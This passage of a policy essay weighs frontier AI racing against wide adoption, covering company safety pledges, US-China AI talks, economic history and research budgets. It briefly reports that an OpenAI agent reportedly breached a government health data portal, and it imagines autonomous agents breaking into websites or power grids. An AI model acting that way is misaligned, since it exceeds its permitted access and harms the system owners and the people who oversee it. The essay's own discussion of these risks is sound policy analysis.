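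By early December, the US government had obtained only voluntary commitments. Six companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports milestones from a follow-up meeting on 3 December, but none of them limits the pace of development. The companies will form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

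Many people distrust the companies' motives. Anthropic's first essay appeared two months before its stock market listing, and rules that slow everyone down can protect the companies already in front. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes reactions ranging from dismissing the essay as marketing for the listing to arguing that pacing is nowhere near enough. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) raises the possibility that the slowdown is a strategic retreat. The companies may have mixed motives, but a commitment that outsiders can check is useful regardless.

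Outside checks on AI companies are incomplete so far. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praises Anthropic and OpenAI for giving evaluators access, but says the companies have not given them the full access an employee would have, partly to protect their intellectual property.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

China could still press ahead if democratic countries slowed AI development. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch a government dialogue on AI. Little cooperation had followed the previous agreement, in 2024, when Xi and then US President Joe Biden said that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. The initial American aim for the new dialogue was limited, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted above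 all to stop non-state actors from obtaining the most powerful models.

At their next summit, in Washington in September, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks in November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Bessent suggested that later discussions could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

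The channel needs a lot of preparation to be useful. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests an alert might follow when an autonomous agent breaks into websites or other online resources in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, and then agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on. Australia says an OpenAI agent has already breached a government health data portal. If an American agent breached a Chinese power grid, Beijing would need a way to find out quickly whether it was an accident or an attack.

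In November, Bessent said that the United States and China had established the dialogue and that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent added that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. In the vaguer Chinese account, reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control.

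None of these commitments restricts how capable a model either country may build, or how quickly. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump also rejected any global regulation that might hold the technology back, while Xi called for coordination on safety. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the September agreement may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He thinks the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

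The dialogue may still help the two governments build trust. Drexler recommends starting with cooperation that does not weaken either side's position, such as joint work on verification methods. Both could keep competing in the meantime and use the results later if they decided to slow down.

### Using a lead to slow down

Some people want a lead because it would give the leader time to be careful. Aschenbrenner argued that a country two years ahead could use part of that time for safety at the critical moment, while a country two months ahead would have to rush. The same reasoning appears in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the leader takes more care over safety the further ahead it is.

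The current lead leaves little room for delay. If a follower is seven months behind and keeps up its own pace, it catches up once the leader has lost seven months in total, whether by stopping or by slowing down. Anthropic's six weeks would use about a fifth of that lead, while Amodei's extra year or two would exceed it. This calculation is somewhat too pessimistic, because followers partly copy the leader and would slow down too, as they do in Gan's model of a pause.

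Amodei proposes that the United States lengthen its lead while slowing down. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and protect models better against theft and distillation. He claims that the United States would keep its lead under coordinated pacing. thezvi agrees that America has room to take reasonable precautions, and thinks the lead is even larger than Amodei does.

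But these measures make China less willing to cooperate. Washington tightened its chip restrictions days before the Shenzhen summit, and China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Alberto quotes a passage in which the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI development. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader's safety equals the gap divided by enmity. A policy that made the gap 50% larger but doubled enmity would therefore reduce the leader's safety by a quarter.

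A leader also speeds up the race it hopes to slow. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but thinks a leading company can pull others towards safer practices. thezvi replies that Anthropic's strategy makes others race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and that even Amodei accepts that a company can set a good example from second place.

A leader also seems unlikely to slow down when the time comes. The closer it got to superintelligence, the more it would gain by continuing, and it would be judging its own safety. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would find that out in time, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause by every relevant party.

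A government that pays for a lead on these grounds could make the promise to slow down more credible by setting the conditions for it before spending the money. Its contracts could specify which test results would halt a training run, and it could let outside evaluators, not the developer, decide whether a model had reached them.

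## If progress is bounded and uneven, why would wide use matter more than the frontier?

If cheaper models stay close behind the best ones, a country gains more from the work it does with AI than from owning the leading model. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the main historical case for this view in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the countries that overtook others during industrial revolutions were those that spread a general-purpose technology through the most industries, even when someone else had invented it. By contrast, the usual explanation, leading-sector theory, is that a country rises by dominating an important new industry and taking most of its profits.

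### Ding's industrial revolutions

Britain's rise in the First Industrial Revolution fits both explanations, because Britain dominated textiles and spread machinery through many other trades. Ding gives more weight to the spread, and credits a large class of mechanical and civil engineers. Mechanics' institutes taught engineering skills at evening lectures, and associations put engineers in touch with scientists and entrepreneurs. Britain also tried to protect its lead by restricting the emigration of skilled steam engineers. The policy largely failed, which Masoud (2026) cites in *Diffuse and Democratize* as a reason not to rely on export controls.

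The Second Industrial Revolution helps test whether wide use matters more than leading the frontier. Germany had the celebrated chemists and led the chemical industry, but the United States overtook Britain. Ding credits machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American manufacturers used in one industry after another. Schneider and Mittelsteadt write in *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* that the United States also trained more chemical engineers than Germany, and that these engineers applied European discoveries across different industries.

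Japan's failed challenge to the United States is a useful test of leading-sector theory. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, and in the early 1990s Japan's output per person reached about 85% of the American level. The theory would have predicted that Japan would overtake the United States. Instead, computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, which had more software engineers to put them to use, and American productivity surged in the late 1990s.

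Ding calls the common factor "skill infrastructure", meaning the education and training that give many people the engineering skills a new technology requires. A general-purpose technology has to be adapted for most of its uses. Someone must work out how to fit an electric motor into a paper mill, or how to use a language model to handle insurance claims, and there are too few inventors to do it all. Ordinary engineers do that work, so a country with many competent engineers can gain more than one with a few brilliant ones.

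In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, testimony to a US Senate committee, Ding (2023) cites an estimate that 93% of productivity growth in high-income countries comes from knowledge that originated abroad. He also cites a study in which research spending and patenting predicted later productivity less well than measures of how widely information about new products and processes circulated. But Ding says that the ability to invent and the ability to adopt usually go together, partly because it is hard to absorb a foreign invention without the unwritten know-how behind it. A country that abandoned frontier research might therefore become worse at using what others discover.

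### Objections to the history

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a set of reviews that includes several objections and a reply from Ding. David Kang thinks Japan was never likely to catch up because its population was so much smaller. He also blames three decades of slow growth on Japan's unwillingness to reform its economy. Ding replies that he measures power by combining an economy's size and efficiency, and that Japan came close on both, with total output reaching 71% of America's. His reply answers the point about population better than the one about reform. Japan's long slump has several possible causes, so it is weak evidence that slow computerisation was the decisive one.

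Daniel Drezner's objection is more serious for a government. A treasury has to judge in advance which technology will be general-purpose, which is much harder than recognizing one in hindsight. The gains may also arrive decades later, long after the politicians who paid for them have left office. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen add that Ding does not specify which institutions make adoption succeed. Ding accepts this and notes that the kind of training that succeeded changed from evening lectures to computer science degrees. His history therefore supports spending on broad technical skills, but it does not identify the courses or institutions a country should fund for AI.

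Ding's record on AI is mixed. In 2023 he told the Senate that Chinese language models were years behind the leading ones, but their average lag since then has been about seven months. The speed with which Chinese developers have followed still supports his more general warning that a lead in invention is a poor guide to long-term economic growth.

### Why electric motors took decades

The economic historian Paul David (1990) explained why a superior technology can take so long to pay off. In 1899, electric motors provided less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories. Farsighted engineers had already predicted that electricity would transform them, but the motors' share took roughly two more decades to reach 50%.

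A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that turned a long shaft, with belts carrying the power from the shaft to each machine. At first, many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, so the factory's layout and most of the work stayed the same. The large gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor (unit drive), which *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* dates to the 1920s. Managers could then place machines in the order the work required and switch them on separately. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, concludes that the most important benefit was greater output from the same labour and capital, rather than the energy saved.

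Owners had good reasons to wait. David found that replacing factories built for steam or water power was unprofitable while they were still serviceable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new electric factory would save $10,000 a year but cost $15,000 a year to finance. A sensible owner would keep the old factory until it wore out, then build an electric one. Better motors would have changed that decision only if they had raised the savings above the financing cost.

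An organisation can adopt AI in either of these ways. A bank that gives its loan officers a chatbot but keeps its approval process is like a factory that only replaced its steam engine. A bank that redesigns the process around what AI does reliably is like a factory that installed unit drive. It has to pay for new software, rewrite job descriptions and perhaps set new rules on who is responsible for a bad loan. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* defends the comparison between electricity and computers against sceptics who think the two spread in quite different ways. Whether the comparison extends to AI depends partly on how much of the redesign AI can do itself.

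### An example with two countries

Suppose a country's gain from AI equals the capability of its AI multiplied by the share of tasks that use it. Country A's AI is 1.3 times as capable as country B's, but A uses AI in 20% of tasks and B in 40%. A's gain is 1.3 × 0.20 = 0.26 and B's is 1 × 0.40 = 0.40, so B gains about 54% more with less capable AI. At these rates of use, A would gain more than B only if its AI were more than twice as capable as B's.

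| Capability of A's AI relative to B's | A's gain at 20% use | B's gain at 40% use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2.6 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 5.2 | 1.04 | 0.40 |

A rapid path reverses the result. If A's relative capability doubled every year, A would overtake B after about seven and a half months. B could respond by using AI more widely, but its gain could not exceed 1, which it would reach by using AI for every task. After two years A would be 5.2 times as capable as B, and would be ahead even if B used AI for everything. Capability has no obvious limit, so a lead in capability that grows fast enough eventually outweighs any lead in use.

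On a gradual path, copying keeps the ratio of the leader's capability to its followers' from growing. A follower seven months behind is less than half as capable as the leader only if capability doubles in under seven months. If capability doubles every two years, the leader is just 22% ahead.

At the recent growth rate of time horizons, the same lag would put the leader ahead by a factor of 3.8, and A would already be winning on that measure. But a model that can work alone for twice as long does not double the value of every task. A patient's appointment reminder is worth the same whether or not the model that wrote it can also spend 16 hours debugging software. The case for diffusion assumes that, for most work, economic value grows more slowly than the best models' capability scores.

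The example also leaves out the link between capability and use. A more reliable model suits more tasks, so frontier research can widen use as well as improve quality. This matters most where AI fails too often for anyone to depend on it.

### Limits on adoption, and where the value lies

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy because adoption is slow. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products that use them, and adopting those products. A new method can appear in a few months, but a hospital must learn how a product performs with its own patients before trusting it, and then change how its staff work. In fields where errors are dangerous, much of the evidence about performance comes only from careful use.

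People who expect a faster transformation reply that old organisations don't have to change because new ones can replace them. A law firm designed around AI could take clients from firms that weren't, much as newly built factories had an advantage over older ones with shafts and belts. Replacement works where customers can switch easily, but it works poorly in state schools, public hospitals, courts and armies, which face little competition from newcomers. Slow adoption is therefore most likely to persist in government-run services, where public money also has the most direct influence.

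Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett reach a similar conclusion in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), without assuming that AI will be limited for long. They argue that formal research accounts for only a modest part of economic growth, and that learning on the job and investment in equipment also matter a great deal. They add that an AI able to do everything a researcher does, including handling experiments and coordinating with other people, could probably do many ordinary jobs as well. Most of the benefit would then come from doing those jobs across the economy.

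If this argument is right, even a successful frontier programme depends on wide use for most of its economic payoff. The argument is a weaker guide to timing. If software research alone accelerated first and later produced much more useful AI, a country that had spent only on adoption might miss out on it.

### How far AI has spread

The share of US businesses that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (2026), in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, and Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*. If it kept rising by half a percentage point a month, half of American businesses would use AI in a little under five years. That would be much faster than electric motors spread, but the two measures differ. A firm counts as a user in the survey even if AI does very little of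 its work, whereas David's figures cover the share of factory power that motors supplied.

Large companies are further ahead. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40% of firms with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. The survey relies on companies' own reports, and managers may not know how much of a change in profit came from AI. Still, if many firms had adopted AI without reorganizing their work around it, one would expect use to rise while the share reporting an effect on profit stayed flat.

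The most detailed evidence comes from a single software company, where *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging adds them to the main version.

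By the tenth month, active developers were submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Much of that rise could have had causes other than AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change in coworkers' output over the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output 1.46-fold. Only about 12% of that increase came when developers first used the tools, and most of the rest came as use accumulated. The effect of accumulated use is less certain, because productive developers may use AI more. Two stricter methods gave smaller estimates, one of which was consistent with AI having no effect.

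AI adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance. This gap resembles the difference between a new factory and an old one, although the newer repositories also used more modern technology.

The extra output also created a bottleneck in review. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, which suggests that quality did not collapse, but reversals would not reveal every defect. The company was also unusually favourable to AI and did not limit which tools its developers could use. He and colleagues therefore treat the result as an upper bound, and they do not measure what the added code was worth.

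MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports a finding by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise correspondingly. At the top of that range, 2.8 times as much coding activity produced 1.3 times as many releases, less than half as many per unit of activity as before. Testing, design and decisions about what to build may have held releases back, or customers may not have wanted more software. Either way, measures of activity overstate the economic benefit so far.

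It is just as hard to say which country uses AI most. In his 2023 testimony, Ding separated the indicators in a global innovation ranking into those for invention and those for adoption. China's average rank was 13.8 for invention and 47.2 for adoption, while America's was 11.9 and 26.9. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that China is probably ahead in adoption, citing its 54% share of the world's new industrial robots and a chatbot with over 100 million daily users. Ding had already warned that popular consumer applications can hide slow adoption by businesses. But the ranking he used relies on 2020 data, which predates current AI systems, so neither comparison settles the question.

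### Could AI agents make adoption easy?

Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might differ from earlier technologies because AI agents can already write software, connect databases and draft training material, whereas electric motors could not redesign a factory. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labelled as written with AI rose from near zero to about 90% in little more than a year, faster than any change in the history of electricity.

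However, software developers are easy to reach. They work entirely on computers, can try a tool the day it appears, and often have automatic tests to check the result. Even there, reaching the target took ten months, people struggled to keep up with reviewing, and the old code benefited little. Agents may also help less with obstacles that arise from law, trust and conflicting interests. For example, an agent that drafts a new hospital procedure cannot decide who is liable if the procedure harms a patient.

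Easy adoption would also weaken part of the case for spending on diffusion. In the example, B leads because A has trouble moving beyond 20% of tasks. If agents could easily solve that problem, A could soon match B's 40%, and its better model would then put it ahead. Wide use gives a country a lasting advantage over rivals only while reorganising work remains difficult. It makes the country richer in either case, which is reason enough to adopt AI if the aim is prosperity rather than relative power.

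### Cyberattack and military power

Some capabilities matter even if hardly anyone uses them. A single team with the best model might find a way into a rival's power grid, and having the model in every office at home wouldn't help the team do it. Multiplying capability by the share of tasks would badly underestimate such a model's value. Ding told the Senate that his argument concerns economic growth and has less bearing on military power, where it may be right to prioritize invention.

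Defence against cyberattack depends much more on diffusion. A frontier model may find a flaw in widely used software, but a fix protects only the computers where it is installed. GLM-5.3's working attacks on the Firefox browser relied on the delay before a fix reaches users. A government worried about cyberattack therefore has reason to pay both for early access to the best models and for updating software at hospitals, utilities and small firms, even if it expects gradual progress.

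Armed forces must also get a new model into service. According to The Cipher Brief, the US military can take over a year to certify a model and its vendor, and the decisive advantage may go to whichever country equips its forces fastest. If the American model is seven months ahead but takes 12 months to reach the troops, a rival that fields its own model in less than five months would have the better one in service. Governments can control this delay, and shortening it could be much cheaper than extending the lead at the frontier.

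Kahl and Mitre take a middle position in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, arguing that being first to the frontier is not enough to win. They describe at least five AI races between the United States and China, including one to innovate and others to integrate AI into the economy and national security organisations. Their view fits the evidence on defence better than treating invention and use as alternatives, but it is less helpful to a government that cannot afford to lead in everything.

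### What a diffusion budget would buy

Ding turned his historical argument into a plan for the United States in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (September 2025). The paper argues that Washington is training for a sprint to build AGI first when it should prepare for a "diffusion marathon". In earlier testimony, Ding had proposed that community colleges train more people to work with AI, applied technology centres help firms try new methods, and field services send advisers to small businesses. He also wanted to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress from 1972 to 1995, so that legislators would have a more balanced view of where countries stand.

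The United States could build some of this on existing organisations. SeedAI's *AI-Ready America Workshop Report*, based on a meeting of about 100 experts, points to libraries, colleges, small business centres and the Cooperative Extension System, a network best known for bringing university research to farmers. These organisations already reach most of the country, but they lack the staff, training and steady funding to help people adopt AI. Hiring and training advisers at these organisations, which already have offices and local contacts, is likely to be faster than creating a new agency.

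Changes to rules can cost even less. Schneider and Mittelsteadt suggest that the government map which existing laws apply to AI, so that firms know what they may do and legislators can find contradictions. They also describe a proposal by the US medical regulator to approve the organisations that make medical software instead of reviewing every product. A developer could then update its software without waiting for approval each time. An approved organisation could release a bad update, so the regulator would need good information about what happens to patients afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend spending on things that become more valuable as automation spreads, such as training, digital records and open government data.

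A country can also pay for the use of its AI abroad. Masoud, a student fellow at Georgetown University, proposes that the US International Development Finance Corporation, which had about $43 billion in combined exposure in 2025, finance data centres, cloud services and reliable electricity in poorer countries. His proposal also includes ready-made designs for digital identity, payments and public procurement. Unlike adoption at home, this would give most of the direct productivity gain to the partner country, while American firms would gain customers and perhaps lessons from the use of their systems.

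### Would firms adopt AI without public help?

Large companies are already adopting AI quickly, so a tax credit for them might mostly pay for purchases they would have made anyway. Public money is easier to justify where one organisation bears the cost and others share the benefit. A firm that trains its workers may lose them to a competitor, and a dental practice that works out how to use AI safely cannot charge every practice that copies it. Small organisations may also struggle to afford AI. At the company in He's study, spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

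Political incentives also tend to favour the frontier. Ding observes that diffusion benefits many scattered groups, whereas support for one leading industry benefits a smaller, more concentrated group. A chip manufacturer has good reason to lobby for a subsidy worth billions, while thousands of small firms that would each gain a little from better advice have much less reason to organise. Governments may therefore spend too little on diffusion even when they believe it matters.

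Some evidence suggests that adoption programmes work, though most of it predates current AI. Ronald Jarmin's *Evaluating the Impact of Manufacturing Extension on Productivity Growth* (1999) found that labour productivity at American plants helped by publicly funded advisers grew by 3.4% to 16% more between 1987 and 1992 than at plants without that help. Some of the difference could reflect the kind of firm that asks for advice. *Does Management Matter?* (2013), by Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, reported an experiment that avoided this problem by giving free consulting to randomly chosen Indian textile plants. Their productivity rose by 17% in the first year compared with plants that did not receive the full programme.

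Those advisers taught methods they already knew would work. Nobody yet has equally reliable methods for using AI, and the tools change every few months. In He and colleagues' study, the date of the company's announcement made little difference by itself, and most of the estimated gain came after months of use. A government that set a national adoption target or paid for a one-day course could easily get more people to open a chatbot without changing how they work. It would do better to fund advisers who stay through the reorganisation, and to start in some places before others so it could compare the results.

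## What should research money buy on each path?

Training new models and running existing ones use the same chips, so frontier work and wide use compete most directly inside the companies that do both. Anthropic told investors that customers had consistently wanted more computing than it could supply. Every chip it used for experiments could therefore have served a paying customer instead.

Those customers also pay for the experiments. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. The outlet estimates that at most 27% of that went to serving paying customers, while at least $5.93 billion, about two-thirds, went to training, research and internal use. Revenue was $16.3 billion, which, after the cost of serving customers, covered the research compute more than twice over. It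 did not cover all the other expenses, such as staff and sales, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* gives an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year. But the company made its first operating profit in the second quarter.

A year earlier, serving customers had taken up to 44% of Anthropic's compute spending. Revenue then grew 14-fold, and the share of compute left for research rose. In this case, wide use paid for frontier work instead of crowding it out. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI gave research the larger share of its compute in 2024 but split it roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025.

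Governments get less of this help. If a public hospital uses AI well, patients benefit and the treasury may collect a little more tax some years later, but there is no customer revenue to fund the next model. Frontier and diffusion programmes therefore compete harder for public budgets than for private ones. They also compete for grid connections, but less for engineers, because few people who can train a frontier model would otherwise be helping clinics adopt AI.

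Chips are also less scarce than the leading laboratories' spending suggests. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together probably used less than half. Developers are also learning to get more out of existing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw compute capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

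### How much would an ideal planner invest?

*GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, is Epoch AI's attempt to calculate the best division of resources for the world as a whole. An imaginary planner chooses how much of the world's output people consume and how much goes into chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital such as factories. The planner aims for the highest possible consumption over time, counting later consumption somewhat less.

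The planner also divides compute between training and running models. Training is a fixed cost because anyone who holds the trained model can copy it, but each run adds to the cost. In GATE, a larger training run widens the range of tasks AI can do, and more compute for running models adds "digital workers" to each of those tasks.

Running a model for longer can partly replace training a bigger one:

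capability = size of the largest training run × (extra running compute)^(1/m)

Here m is between about 1 and 2. If m is 2, letting a model use 100 times as much compute on a task improves its abilities as much as making the training run ten times larger. This substitution stops working after a few factors of ten, and some tasks need a bigger model no matter how long a small one runs.

Which option is cheaper then depends on how many people use the model. In an invented example, the bigger training run costs an extra $900 million, and the smaller model can match its results if it runs for longer, at $100 per task instead of $1. The smaller model is then cheaper only up to about nine million tasks. Wide use is therefore one of the best economic reasons to train a larger model, and a country with few users has less reason to pay for one.

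Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, says the best level of investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that under the model's default settings, the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. The world's workers earn around $50 trillion a year. If AI could eventually do all of their work, reaching that point six months sooner would be worth $25 trillion by a crude estimate.

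The planner spends this money long before AI produces much, only because full automation will come. Potlogea and Ho also modeled a more cautious planner, who thinks there is a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks and who undervalues research because its benefits spread to others. Investment fell to about 15% of world output, mostly because of the doubt about automation, but that is still far more than anyone spends. If the planner were certain that automation would stop at 30%, the main reason for investing so far ahead of use would disappear.

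Epoch AI recommends reading these results as a description of how the forces interact, so the figures shouldn't serve as a budget. Potlogea and Ho themselves consider the default forecast of 23% economic growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. GATE leaves out the slow spread of technology through firms and assumes that software can replace human labour in every task without robots.

Critics also disagree about the direction of the error. The forecaster Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, argues that its assumptions effectively ignore superhuman AI researchers, which would make it much too cautious about a rapid path. He adds that it does not separately account for the compute developers use for experiments. This is a large omission. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final training runs took only 12.3% of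 research compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, compared with about 10% at OpenAI.

The economist Ben Golub objects that GATE holds constant how much people and AI complement each other, although this is likely to change as AI improves. An AI assistant that makes an experienced lawyer more valuable today might supervise or replace the lawyer later. He also points out that the planner counts the benefits of faster AI research but not its possible harms, such as loss of control over weapons. Once a government includes those harms, it is no longer obvious that the world invests too little in AI research, and slower development could be better for society.

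### When waiting finishes a project sooner

A government that knows which research it wants must still decide when to start. In December 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues worked out when astronomers should postpone a long calculation and buy a faster computer later (*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*). The paper is partly a joke, but its mathematics applies to any research whose tools keep improving.

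Suppose research tools double in speed every τ (tau) years, and a project would take T years with today's tools. If the team waits s years, buys the best tools available and then keeps them to the end, it finishes after

s + T × 2^(−s/τ) years

Waiting helps as long as T is greater than τ/ln 2, or about 1.44τ. Take a ten-year project whose tools double in speed every two years. Waiting one month costs a month but makes the tools about 3% faster, which takes 3.4 months off the work. As the wait goes on, the project gets shorter and each further month saves less. The team should start when the project would take 2.9 years, because from then on a month of waiting saves less than a month of work. The best wait is

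(τ/ln 2) × ln(T × ln 2/τ)

which here is 3.6 years, so the team finishes after 6.5 years instead of ten.

| Tools double in speed every | Best wait for a ten-year project | Finished after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.8 years | 4.2 years |
| 2 years | 3.6 years | 6.5 years |
| 5 years | 2.4 years | 9.6 years |
| 10 years | None | 10 years |

On a rapid path, τ could be two years or less for research that runs on computers. On a gradual path, it might be ten years, in which case the team should start at once. If τ is five years, the benefit of waiting is so small that almost any harm from delay would outweigh it.

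The right τ is the one for the whole project, which can be much longer than the doubling time of a benchmark score. In one study, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. A ten-year research project would take 3.6 years if research sped up by 180%, but 7.7 years if it sped up by 30%.

The formula also assumes that the team buys its tools once, but a team that rents AI can switch to each new model. If tools double in speed every two years, a team that starts a ten-year project immediately and always uses the latest tools finishes in 4.3 years. That is more than two years sooner than a team that waits the optimal 3.6 years and buys once. Waiting therefore makes most sense for purchases that lock a team in, such as chips and specialised equipment. Waiting can still save money, since the team that waits pays salaries for 2.9 years instead of 4.3.

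Many projects include work that better tools cannot speed up. Suppose a medical study needs five years to follow its patients and another five to analyse the results with today's tools. If the researchers start now and buy their analysis tools in year five, the analysis takes under 11 months and the study finishes in 5.9 years. Each year they wait to enrol patients delays the result by almost a year. Rapid AI progress is therefore a reason to start slow measurements earlier, even while postponing the analysis.

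Early work has other benefits that the formula omits. It trains people, reveals which questions were badly posed, and may give partial results that others can use straight away. The trend may also not last. *Simulations* (2012) repeats the argument for waiting but warns that Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, is only an extrapolation that will fail at some point. Suppose a project would take 10 years with today's tools, and a team waits 3.6 years to buy better ones because tools have been doubling in speed every two years. If tools stop improving after the first year, the team finishes after 10.7 years, later than if it had started at once.

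### What to buy on each path

The table applies this reasoning to the main kinds of public research spending.

| Research | Rapid path | Gradual path |
|---|---|---|
| Basic science | Start slow experiments and field studies now, postpone large analyses | Steady grants, including for projects that take a decade |
| New approaches to AI | Short grants that researchers can redirect | Longer and larger grants, in case current methods stall |
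| Public compute | Rented capacity, with contracts that allow upgrades | Some owned machines, shared by many users |
| Public datasets | Collect measurements that take years to gather | Collect records that help firms and services adapt existing models |
| Automated laboratories | Prepare many sites early | Build a few where experiments are repetitive |
| Evaluation | Test unreleased models, especially for dangerous skills and AI research | Test reliability in hospitals, schools and other workplaces |
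| Security | Protect model weights and research methods | Keep ordinary computer systems up to date |
| Safety | Experienced staff, compute and access to frontier models | Training, theory and a larger field |

Public compute and public datasets often share a budget line, but they lose value differently. GATE uses estimates that computing hardware loses about 30% of its value each year. At that rate, a $100 million machine would be worth about $34 million after three years. A well-documented set of medical scans and outcomes can also go out of date, but developers can still train each new model on it. If progress is rapid, a government should favour data over machines, unless it needs its own machines for secrecy or to guarantee access.

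Software research has a related advantage in GATE, where a better algorithm makes all existing chips more productive, while better hardware improves only chips bought later. A country that cannot buy many more chips could still get more from those it has by funding research on more efficient ways to run models. Those gains help widespread use of AI at least as much as they help frontier work.

Research on new approaches to AI is the hardest item to assign to one path. On a rapid path, the leading laboratories may use their own AI to test thousands of ideas before a university receives its grant. On a gradual path, the current approach may run into a limit that more compute cannot remove. Alternatives would then be most valuable, and companies that have committed billions to the current approach might be slow to look for them. Funding for this research has to cover failed attempts. If a public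 programme resembled the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, a budget that covered only the final training run would pay for between a tenth and a quarter of the computing bill.

Automated laboratories use robots to carry out experiments that software has planned. Buying them now would lock a government into equipment that will soon be obsolete, which is a reason to wait. But if AI starts to propose far more drugs and materials than scientists can test, laboratory capacity will be scarce just when it is most valuable. A government can therefore pay early for the buildings, power connections and safety permits, which take years to put in place and go out of date slowly, and order the robots later.

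Evaluation is cheap by comparison. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose a budget of at least $84 million a year and a staff of 184 for CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. That budget is about 0.7% of what Anthropic alone would spend in a year on training, research and internal use at its early 2026 rate. The money would also pay for people placed inside the companies, which matters more on a rapid path, where a set of tests may be too easy by the time anyone publishes it.

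Fist and colleagues, who work with the American think tank Institute for Progress, also want the government to invest in verification technology, which would let rivals check how data centres use their chips without seeing each other's secrets. One method measures a data centre's power use to infer whether it is training a model or serving customers. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on such methods, and none of the methods is mature. New hardware takes years to design and install, so a government that waited to fund this work until it wanted an agreement with a rival would have no way to check that the rival kept it.

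### Safety research with a deadline

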